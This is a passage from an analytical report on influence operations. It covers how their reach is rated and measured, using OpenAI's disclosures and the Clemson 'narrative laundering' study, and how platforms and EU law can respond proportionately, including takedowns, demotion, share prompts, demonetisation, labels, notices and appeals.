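The two "false front" operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 had mixed results. The Iranian operators wrote batches of comments in English and Persian that drew few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Their articles did much better. The operators placed almost 100 of them, under the names of seven invented journalists, in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. OpenAI put the comments in Category Two and the articles in Category Four (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*).

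An outlet's follower count doesn't measure how many people read an article, and some of these placements needed no editor's approval. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive US site where anyone can sign up and write. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, is a stronger case. It published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News figures repeated in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

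"Dark Clark", the Russian operation, is the first that OpenAI has placed in Category Five. Its operators reported to their superiors that they had emailed schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority. The emails instructed schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did so. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

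The rating depends on who reacted, and a handful of people could be enough to produce it. Nobody has published how many Poles or Peruvians heard the story. The case is also hard to place on the scale, because a school apparently held an event because of a forged email, which could count as concrete action and so as Category Six. Analysts might reasonably disagree, so a record of the rating should include the fact behind it as well as the number.

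The operators' own reports are poor evidence because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI looked for matching stories in the press. Checking can lower a campaign's category as well as raise it. An earlier Category Three rating of a Russian operation relied partly on its media partnerships, which OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes as probably fictional.

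After exposing 30 covert operations, OpenAI concluded that those that get material into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. That is plausible, but part of the difference comes from how the scale defines its categories. An article in a mainstream outlet is rated Category Four however few people read it, while a post can get millions of views on one platform and stay in Category Two. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but has limits for others. For example, an operation aimed at a few officials could succeed with a single email.

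The International Burke Institute, the fake institute in the table, is also hard to categorise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate website that presented a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation's social media posts typically got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three and thought it was more significant for what the operators had built than for whom they had reached.

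### Attention: eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

Storm-1516, the Russian operation behind the false videos about James Talarico, has also invented purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, Olena Zelenska. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* traces the false claim that Zelenska spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery and got a shop employee fired. The story appeared on the website of The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, and on other African news sites.

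Narrative laundering means hiding where a story came from by passing it through other people. The operators invent the story and publish it somewhere obscure. Influencers who work with them then bring it into communities that want to believe it, and ordinary users repeat it without knowing its origin. These users are unwitting amplifiers, though the operators ask them for nothing and rely on them liking the story.

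A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* measured how much of the conversation such stories took up. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of the study's authors, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. The researchers chose 11 stories that Storm-1516 had spread over about a year and a half, all about extravagant purchases, including a villa in Egypt and a Bugatti.

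The design depends on unusual words. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the operation did, and it is hard to pass on the story without using the word "Cartier". For each story, the researchers counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy, and then those that also contained the story's keyword:

share of the conversation = posts with "Zelenskyy" and the keyword ÷ all posts with "Zelenskyy"

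They tracked this share for several weeks before each story appeared, when it was close to zero, and compared it with the share afterwards. This comparison is the main control because it shows how often people would use the words together without the story. The researchers also read a large sample of complete posts to check that they were interpreting the counts correctly. The method needs only counts, so it doesn't require full access to posts, which X no longer offers cheaply.

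In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy. Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate that figure. Because the baseline was near zero, the rise is hard to explain by anything except the stories, particularly for a word like "Cartier". A word like "yacht" could turn up for other reasons, but probably not in the week after the story in most cases.

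#### What the 8 per cent includes

A keyword search finds posts from the operation itself and from people mocking the story, as well as from people who believed it. Measuring how far real people carried a story requires separating these groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500,000 posts mention Zelenskyy in one week and 40,000 of them (8 per cent) also mention a yacht. If 5,000 of those came from the operation's accounts and influencers, and 8,000 from people who mocked or debunked the story, then 27,000 came from people who passed it on in earnest, or 5.4 per cent of all posts mentioning Zelenskyy. Reading a random sample of 400 of the 40,000 posts would be enough for a rough estimate of the split.

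The count can also be too low, because it misses posts that joke about the story without using the word or share it as a picture.

A story's share of the conversation doesn't show that it displaced other subjects. If 460,000 posts would have appeared anyway and the 40,000 about the yacht were additional, the story still has an 8 per cent share. To show displacement, a researcher would also need to find a fall in the number of other posts. An average over 11 stories can also hide large differences, since ten stories at 3 per cent and one at 58 per cent would average 8 per cent.

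The figure isn't comparable with the much smaller share of political content, 0.3 per cent, that came from deceptive networks in the 2020 US election study. The Clemson team measured what people posted about one man in the week after a new story about him, while the election study measured all the political content its participants saw on Facebook over 41 days.

### Why reach is not persuasion

Linvill argues that Storm-1516 is not necessarily trying to change beliefs. He says changing what people talk about can be as powerful, because politicians may take the conversation for public opinion. This is a reasonable explanation of how a campaign could work without persuading anyone, but the 8 per cent figure doesn't test it. Testing it would take evidence that officials noticed the conversation, misread it and acted differently.

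Persuasion is harder to show because it requires a comparison with what people would have believed if they had never seen the posts. People who see a campaign's material often already agree with it. If 70 per cent of a page's viewers oppose immigration, and 70 per cent of the same people opposed it before they found the page, the page has reached many people but produced no net change in their views. A survey taken only afterwards would make it look effective.

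Di Marco and colleagues note that journalists and governments often claim that influence campaigns have decisive effects, while scientific studies often find no measurable effect. They cite a 2023 study in which Gregory Eady and others looked at Americans who saw the Internet Research Agency's tweets before the 2016 election. The study found no meaningful relationship between seeing the tweets and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

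A study that finds no measurable effect may still have missed a small one. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of one percentage point in a belief that half the population holds, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Few studies of influence campaigns are close to that size, and in the 2020 election study the results on beliefs were unclear even for the two networks with enough exposed participants. A study of a few thousand people can rule out a large effect but not a one-point change, which could decide a close election.

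Reach can matter without persuasion. An operator who earns advertising income from a page gets paid whatever the viewers think. A false accusation can frighten or humiliate its target even if most readers reject it. The analyst should name the outcome, such as income, harassment or an official's response, and look for evidence of it instead of treating a view count as evidence of all of them.

### Known cases are a biased sample

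The ratings in this section cover only operations that were detected. Detection depends on factors that also affect reach, so these operations may differ from undetected ones.

Some of this bias makes campaigns look weaker than they are. OpenAI finds operators who use ChatGPT, and fake accounts that post repetitive comments are easier to trace than a single page whose posts real people share. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 campaigns exist and 20 reach a wide audience. If investigators catch half of the 80 small campaigns but only a tenth of the 20 large ones, they will know of 40 small campaigns and two large ones. The share of campaigns that fail to reach a wide audience would then appear to be about 95 per cent, when it is actually 80 per cent. Early removal has a similar effect, because investigators can't see how far a campaign would have spread if a company hadn't shut it down in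 its first month.

Another bias makes campaigns look stronger, because journalists and fact-checkers notice stories that have already spread. Linvill described the 11 Zelenskyy stories as very well documented, and a story that nobody noticed would have been less likely to be documented. NewsGuard calls Storm-1516 one of the most prolific Russian operations, so it may also have produced many stories that failed. The 8 per cent is best read as the average for stories that got noticed.

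Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report rated higher than Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first Category Five operation. Influence campaigns may have become better at reaching people, but OpenAI may also have become better at finding complicated ones, or the operators of "Dark Clark" may have been unusually careless in writing up their work with ChatGPT. OpenAI thought AI had made some of the work in both October operations easier, but that they otherwise closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

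A fairer sample would start from posts instead of campaigns. A researcher could randomly select several hundred viral posts on a subject, investigate each one, and report how many belonged to a campaign. This would be slow and would miss well-hidden organisers, but the sample would not be limited to campaigns that had already been caught.

### What only the platforms can see

Outsiders cannot fill some gaps with better methods, because only the platforms have the data. For example, when someone retweeted a post that a friend had retweeted, Twitter's data service recorded only the link to the original author, so every cascade looked like a star with the author in the middle. To rebuild the reshare trees for the British election, Di Marco and colleagues used follower lists and assumed that people had retweeted from the most recent retweeter they followed. They had to treat anyone who followed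 none of the earlier retweeters as disconnected.

| Data that outsiders usually lack | What it would show | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Who reshared from whom | How much of a cascade passed through each account | A guess from follower lists and times |
| Whether a view came from a page, a friend's share or a recommendation | The real value of R, and how much the ranking system added | None for most posts |
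| The number of different people behind a view count | How many people saw the post | Surveys, or volunteers who share their own data |
| Which reactions the platform has judged fake | How much engagement came from real people | Checking a random sample of accounts |
| Deleted posts, comments and accounts | The full campaign, including its failures | Copies saved at the time |
| What each person saw before and after | Whether exposure came before a change in behaviour | Experiments and repeated surveys |

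Platforms could fill in the first five rows from their own records, as Meta partly did for the 2020 election study. Di Marco and colleagues point out that a company with complete data could run their calculations directly, although only after a post had spread. An outsider investigating a viral post today can usually report its visible reactions, the large accounts that shared it, and any view count, along with when that count was recorded. People outside the company still don't know how many viewers saw the post because a friend passed it on.

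## Choosing a response

Once analysts know who ran a campaign and how far it spread, they can compare possible responses. Platforms have the most options. They can remove accounts, rank posts lower, slow sharing, stop payments, add labels and notify people. Researchers can report what they find to the platform or the public, while public bodies can warn people and enforce the law. Some of these measures mainly affect the organiser, but others affect millions of people who did nothing wrong, so different measures need different amounts of evidence.

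### What the platforms' rules cover

| Platform | Deception it bans | What it allows | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Networks of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups that mislead people about who or where their operators are | Uninvolved people and communities may stay when Meta removes a network | Removal of the network |
| TikTok | Accounts that secretly work together to sway public debate, undeclared posting for foreign governments, and sales of likes or followers | Several accounts for purposes such as fan content | Bans, limits on posting and recommendation, removal of fake likes |
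| X | Fake personas, several accounts boosting the same post, and swapping or buying engagement | Open coordination for or against a cause, and up to ten accounts with different purposes | Account locks, reduced reach, suspension |
| YouTube | Spam, impersonation and inflated view counts; mass-produced videos cannot earn money | Similar videos, if the substance of each differs | Removal of videos, loss of income, closure of the channel |

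The X entries come from X's *Authenticity* (2025), and the TikTok entries come from TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed in April. TikTok replaced the guidelines in that report on 24 September 2026. The rules on deception are probably the same, because ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, an automated summary, lists substantive changes only to the section on regulated goods.

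TikTok calls a group of accounts a covert influence operation only if they coordinate, mislead people or TikTok's systems, and try to manipulate public debate (Pegum, 2024, *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*). Operators who use an election only to make money usually don't meet the third condition, but TikTok still removes them under its rules on spam and fake engagement. An analyst reporting an account to TikTok therefore doesn't have to prove a political motive.

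A genuine user who answers a prompt or shares a campaign's post doesn't break these rules on deception, but may break a rule on content. TikTok bans misinformation that could cause significant harm, whatever the poster intended. X bans sharing fabricated media as authentic if it could cause widespread confusion on public issues. Someone who believes a fake news video, downloads it and posts it could break either rule.

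### Removing seed accounts and their posts

Removing a seed account stops it from posting and can undo some of the spread of its earlier posts. When the original post disappears from Facebook, reshares remain on people's profiles but no longer show its content. On X, plain reposts disappear, and quote posts show a notice in place of the original. Screenshots and uploaded copies survive on both, so the platforms also have to search for those.

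Removal prevents far more views when it happens early. In the earlier cascade example, with 50,000 expected views and an R of 0.8, removing the post and its reshares after two rounds of sharing would prevent about half the views, while removing them after nine rounds would prevent about a tenth.

Organisers also come back after their accounts are removed. By December 2024, TikTok had removed more than 70,000 accounts for covert influence that year, and Pegum says that tens of thousands of them belonged to networks trying to return. Removal still sets organisers back, because they usually have to rebuild an audience for each new account.

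Takedowns harm genuine users mainly by deleting their comments and communities. The Sri Lankan network that ISD investigated included 39 groups with 150,000 members, some of whom presumably used the groups to talk to each other. Meta's policy allows it to remove the operators and leave such a group to its uninvolved members. That would be fairer than deleting the group if a genuine member takes over and the group's history shows who used to run it.

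Platforms should also keep copies of removed material for researchers, which Meta did not always do with the deceptive networks from 2020. According to Appel and colleagues, Meta publicly disclosed its removals of coordinated inauthentic behaviour but often did not disclose its removals of other deceptive networks, even though the financially motivated ones in their study reached more people.

### Ranking engagement bait lower

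Ranking a post lower leaves it online but shows it to fewer people. When Facebook began doing this to engagement bait in December 2017, Silverman and Huang said that pages that used it repeatedly would lose more reach than pages that used it once. The policy began in English and covered 23 languages by June 2018. Norwegian was not among them, so the policy may not have applied to the foreign-run pages that post to Norwegians, unless Facebook added the language later.

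Meta's current guideline, *Engagement Bait*, has a large gap. It covers posts that explicitly request votes, shares, comments, tags or likes, but exempts fundraising, petitions, searches for missing people and urgent information about disasters. It also exempts posts that ask people to engage to show whether they support an issue.

Much of the political bait in influence campaigns seems to fit that last exemption. In one caption, the Sri Lankan network told people to share if they wanted Britain to put its "own people" before foreigners, which is a request to show support for a position on immigration. The network's most popular AI-generated image, which got 123,000 likes according to ISD, showed soldiers at the Cliffs of Dover and asked whether people wanted the military to "secure the borders".

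The exemption protects sincere campaigners who use the same words, and removing it would hurt them more often than it would hurt the organisers of influence campaigns. But it also makes the engagement-bait guideline poorly suited to stopping political influence campaigns, even if Meta enforces it perfectly.

#### Does Meta still enforce it?

Meta still has its rule on engagement bait. *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* lists it, and *Content Distribution Guidelines* does not include it among the 14 guidelines that Meta removed in July 2025. The removed guidelines included those on suspicious virality, on pages that Meta's systems predicted were spam, and on "inauthentic sharing", under which Meta could reduce the reach of people who artificially boosted engagement. These could have applied to a campaign regardless of its wording.

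A published rule doesn't prove that a platform enforces it, however. In October 2024 Meta admitted that since 2022 it had not demoted posts for coming from suspected fake accounts, a change missing from its change log. Neither the engagement-bait guideline nor the change log gives the number of posts affected. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the size of a demotion can depend on the poster's past violations and on how confident Meta's systems are, so similar posts may lose different amounts of reach.

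Outsiders can see that engagement bait still does well on Facebook, but not how well it would do without Meta's rule for ranking it lower. The rule's political scope is narrow, and nobody outside Meta can tell how consistently Meta applies it. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many posts it ranks lower each quarter and how much reach they lose.

#### Changing the ranking for everyone

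A platform can also give less weight to predicted comments and shares on all posts. It can do this without first identifying a campaign, but genuine discussions lose reach too. The X code that Mick studied describes a narrower rule of this kind, for posts that push people to reply. The 2020 feed experiments could not show how much reducing these weights would hold back a campaign in particular.

### Adding friction before a share

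Friction is a small extra step that gives people a moment to think before sharing. In October 2020, shortly before the US election, Twitter began showing people who pressed "retweet" a box that invited them to add a comment. It later reported that plain retweets fell by 23 per cent, posts with an added comment rose by 26 per cent, and sharing overall fell by about 20 per cent. Many of the added comments were a single word, and Twitter ended the trial in December.

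Twitter had changed its recommendations at about the same time, so the box may not have caused the whole fall. But a modest fall in sharing can cause a much larger fall in views. In the cascade example, a fifth fewer shares would lower R from 0.8 to 0.64 and cut total views from 50,000 to about 28,000. Sharing could fall by less in a particular campaign, because people who feel strongly about a post may share it despite any warning.

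Friction can also target particular posts. In 2021 TikTok reported that a warning on videos with unverified claims had reduced sharing by 24 per cent in a test. Its guidelines still provide for prompts before people share unconfirmed content. A targeted prompt affects far fewer people than Twitter's did. It also lets viewers decide whether to share, so it suits cases where a platform suspects a campaign but cannot yet prove one.

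A general prompt burdens each person only slightly, but the burden can add up. It slows emergency warnings and calls to protest as well as influence campaigns, and people who see prompts constantly may stop reading them.

### Stopping creator payments

Withdrawing payments is one of the better-targeted measures against organisers who want money, because it cuts the income of the person running the page without taking anything away from viewers.

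YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule to "inauthentic content" on 15 July 2025. The rule covers mass-produced or repetitive content, such as AI-generated videos that use generic templates and add no original insight. It applies to the whole channel, so a few videos that break it can end payments for all the channel's videos. Reviewers may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and descriptions.

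The change was smaller than many creators feared. YouTube described it as a clarification of an existing rule, and PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* reports that authentic work made with AI tools can still earn money. The word "inauthentic" is misleading because the rule concerns how repetitive a channel's videos are. It can apply to a channel that openly names its owner and may not apply to one with a false identity and varied videos.

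The 20 Alberta channels seem to fit the rule because they shared scripts and had nearly identical introductions. Applying it would have stopped their income without taking down their videos. Another YouTube rule bars paid creators from drawing engagement to content that breaks YouTube's policies and then deleting or disguising that content. An analyst who sees a channel delete its political videos and switch to true crime should therefore report the old titles as well as the new ones.

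Meta had suitable rules in the Sri Lankan case too. Under its payment policy, polarising or inflammatory content about immigration was restricted and might earn less or nothing. ISD judged that Meta enforced this poorly. Fifty-six of the network's pages also ran advertisements, including political ones that appeared to break Meta's policies. Enforcing these rules better would probably have done more than adding a new one.

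Payment rules don't affect organisers who earn money elsewhere, such as from advertising on their own websites or selling courses, or states that pay their own staff. There is also little public evidence on how many operators give up after losing their income rather than opening another page. Genuine creators who work from a template, such as makers of short language lessons, could lose income by mistake. YouTube can delay payments for up to 90 days while it investigates, which could be serious for creators who live on them.

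### Labels for AI content and location

Labels inform people and leave the decision to them. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-made scenes and people. It bans some AI-made content even when it is labeled, including videos that imitate a real news source or show a public figure taking a political position they have not taken.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested AI labels on nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling headlines "false". Videos may work differently, but the result suggests that AI labels make people a little more cautious about everything that carries them, including honest work.

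Viewers who are used to labels may take an unlabelled video as real, and TikTok labelled hardly any of the "Stolen Faces" videos. Labels also don't help viewers who already know that a video is synthetic but don't know who runs the page.

A location label addresses that gap more directly. X's country display, introduced in November 2025, seems to have reduced activity by accounts that misrepresented their location, although some of its labels were wrong. X puts the country on a separate page opened from an account's profile, so people can easily share a post from their feed without seeing the label.

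Platforms should treat a mismatch between an account's location and the country it writes about as a reason to check the account, but should not penalize it for the mismatch alone, because many people write about a country they no longer live in. Showing their location would endanger some of them, so platforms should let people at risk hide it or show only a region.

### Telling people afterwards

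Facebook and Twitter told some users that they had interacted with Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA). In December 2017, Facebook opened a help page where people could check whether they had liked or followed one of the IRA's pages or Instagram accounts. In January 2018, Twitter announced that it was emailing 677,775 people in the US who had followed the IRA's accounts or retweeted or liked their tweets. It later raised the total to about 1.4 million.

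Twitter's method was better for unwitting amplifiers because it contacted them and included people who had only retweeted a post. Facebook's tool depended on people looking for it, and it left out anyone who had seen or shared an IRA post through a friend without following the page. Appel and colleagues cite an estimate that the IRA's potential audience on Facebook was 126 million people over two years. Most of them would have found nothing in the tool.

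Neither company appears to have published evidence that the notices changed what people believed or shared. The best argument for them is that people have a reasonable interest in knowing who was behind something they passed on. The notices are also cheap and don't restrict anyone.

A platform has to decide whom to notify. In the 2020 election study, about 2.1 million of the nearly 37 million people who saw network posts on Facebook reshared them. Notifying those who reshared would reach the people who might want to delete a post or tell their friends, while notifying everyone who saw one would mostly puzzle people who don't remember it.

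The wording of a notice should fit everyone who receives it. ISD found that accounts belonging to two Reform UK politicians had shared the Sri Lankan network's content, while a Labour and a Green councillor had responded to it critically. "You interacted with a page run from Sri Lanka that presented itself as British" is accurate for all four, but "You were fooled by a foreign campaign" is wrong for at least two of them and insulting to the others. A company should also wait for strong evidence before sending a notice, because it cannot easily take back a message to millions of people.

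### Warning people in advance

Platforms and public bodies can also explain a trick before people meet it, an approach called prebunking. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made short videos about techniques such as emotional language and scapegoating. They ran some as YouTube advertisements and asked viewers a test question within a day. Viewers recognised the technique about 5 per cent more often than people who had not seen the videos.

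That is a small effect from a very cheap measure. The test measured recognition rather than sharing, and did so soon after the video, so it provides little evidence about an election months later. A warning about engagement bait could explain that a patriotic page may have foreign owners and that even an angry comment can help a post spread. Appel and colleagues similarly suggest combining action against networks with measures that address why people reshare their posts.

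A public body has to be careful when it warns about a particular story. Repeating a false claim can bring it to people who had never heard it, and a government that warns about its critics' favourite story will look partisan. It is safer to describe the technique and give the evidence without commenting on the political opinion.

Researchers face a similar choice about whether to publicize a campaign. If it has almost no genuine audience, reporting it privately to the platform avoids giving it one. This matters when the operators want fact-checkers' attention, as Matryoshka's do. If real people are already sharing the posts, a public report can help them. The report should describe the seed accounts, state how confident the researchers are in each finding, and omit the names of ordinary people who shared the posts.

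### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms manage the risk from fake accounts and influence campaigns, but it does not ban the accounts or order platforms to remove the campaigns. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services pose to matters such as elections and public debate. Article 34 requires them to analyse how intentional manipulation, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", affects those risks.

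Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, with particular attention to fundamental rights. It lists options, including changing recommendation systems and clearly marking deepfakes, but leaves the choice to the platform. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. In December 2024, after the Romanian vote, the Commission opened a case against TikTok over election risks, including coordinated manipulation of the platform's recommendations.

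The DSA also protects users whom platforms act against. Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it removes a post, ranks it lower, stops payments or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone cannot decide the complaint. They can also go to an independent dispute body. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks, which could fill some of the gaps in measuring reach.

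The threat of fines could push platforms to remove too much, since a missed campaign attracts more attention than a wrongly suspended user. Platforms' duty to respect fundamental rights and users' right to complain are meant to limit this. Both depend on people noticing a decision and knowing they can challenge it.

### Why unwitting amplifiers should not face penalties

A penalty usually punishes a choice or discourages someone from repeating it. Unwitting amplifiers chose to share a post but not to help a campaign, so penalising them for helping it punishes them for something they didn't choose. The penalty also can't help them avoid the next campaign unless it comes with an explanation of how they could have recognised this one.

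Penalizing people who reshare these posts would also punish conservatives more often. Appel and colleagues found that the people whom deceptive networks reached were older and more conservative than Facebook users in general, and that resharers resembled this audience in several respects. They would be punished for sharing posts that a sincere page could have published without penalty.

The main counterargument is that false claims do harm whatever the sharer intended. Meta takes this view in its misinformation policy, under which it may reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly share certain kinds of misinformation, stop them from advertising or remove them. A reasonable middle position is for a platform to remove the post or show it to fewer people without recording a violation against everyone who shared it. Before acting against a repeat sharer, the platform should warn them and count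 only what they share afterwards. The DSA similarly requires platforms to warn users who frequently post clearly illegal content before suspending them, and to consider those users' intentions where these can be identified.

People who knowingly spread a foreign page's content are a harder case, but openly agreeing with the page is not deception. There is little reason to treat them differently from anyone else with the same opinion unless they hide a payment, run fake accounts or break a content rule.

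#### How appeals should work

Platforms sometimes suspend real users by mistake. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that X users were losing their accounts for "inauthentic behaviors", although many said they had done little more than like or repost. Some said X rejected their appeals instantly. X's product lead said that a new spam filter had wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours, and that X had restored 99 per cent of those affected. That is a good recovery rate, but it followed a public outcry about a fault that hit many people at once, and a single user flagged by mistake is much less likely to be noticed.

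Even a small error rate can affect many accounts when a platform suspends them in bulk. TechNave's *X suspended 800 million accounts in a year to combat spam* (2026) reports figures that X gave to UK lawmakers. If 1 in 1,000 of those suspensions were wrong (a hypothetical rate), X would have suspended 800,000 accounts by mistake.

Appeals can also fail for experts. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok removed a fact-checker's video on how to avoid misinformation and then rejected the appeal.

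When someone appeals an accusation of belonging to a campaign, the decision should depend on whether the organisers controlled the account or paid its owner. Devices, logins or payments that link the account to the organisers are evidence of this, but sharing the same posts is not, because unwitting amplifiers do that too. The platform should have to produce the evidence, since a person cannot easily prove that they didn't know something. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the case. If the person wins, the platform should restore their account and reach, and delete any violation from their record, even if the campaign's post stays down.

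### Matching the response to the finding

Evidence that a page belongs to a network is often weak, and acting on it can shut down genuine pages. If a third of the pages that match a network's clues are unconnected to it, removing 90 matching pages would close about 30 genuine ones. When the evidence is weak, the analyst should save the posts, write down what further evidence would settle the question, and set a date to look again.

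Waiting can also do harm, such as on the day before an election. A platform can then use a temporary, reversible measure, such as a prompt before sharing. TikTok's guidelines allow it to make an account's posts harder to find during a review if it suspects the account of covertly working for a foreign entity. The platform should lift such a measure when the review ends, and should tell the account's owner about it unless that would ruin the investigation.

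| What the evidence shows | Platform | Researcher or public body | People who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt, and nothing else unusual | Apply the ordinary bait rule, with its exemptions | Take no action | No action |
| Similar accounts, but an innocent explanation is still plausible | Don't remove them; review, with a temporary prompt only if the possible harm is serious and close | Save the posts, set a date to recheck, publish no accusation | No action |
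| Mostly fake reactions, buyer unknown | Remove the fake reactions and the accounts behind them | Report the pattern without naming a buyer | Restore anyone flagged by mistake |
| One operator with a false identity who wants money | Stop payments and advertising; remove the page if it breaks the rules on deception | Publish the location and the evidence for it | Tell those who reshared |
| A proven network of seed accounts with false identities | Remove the accounts, posts and copies; keep an archive | Publish findings with a confidence level for each | Tell those who reshared; no penalty |
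| The same network, aimed at an election or linked to a state | As above, urgently | Alert election authorities; warn the public about the technique | Tell those who reshared; no penalty |
| Paid creators who didn't know who was paying | Label or remove the undisclosed advertising; ask who placed the order | Investigate the buyer and the go-between | No penalty for viewers |
| Real people campaigning openly together | Leave the posts up | Describe the campaign accurately, if at all | No action |
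| A false story with no organiser | Apply the ordinary misinformation rules to the post | Publish a correction | Show them the correction |
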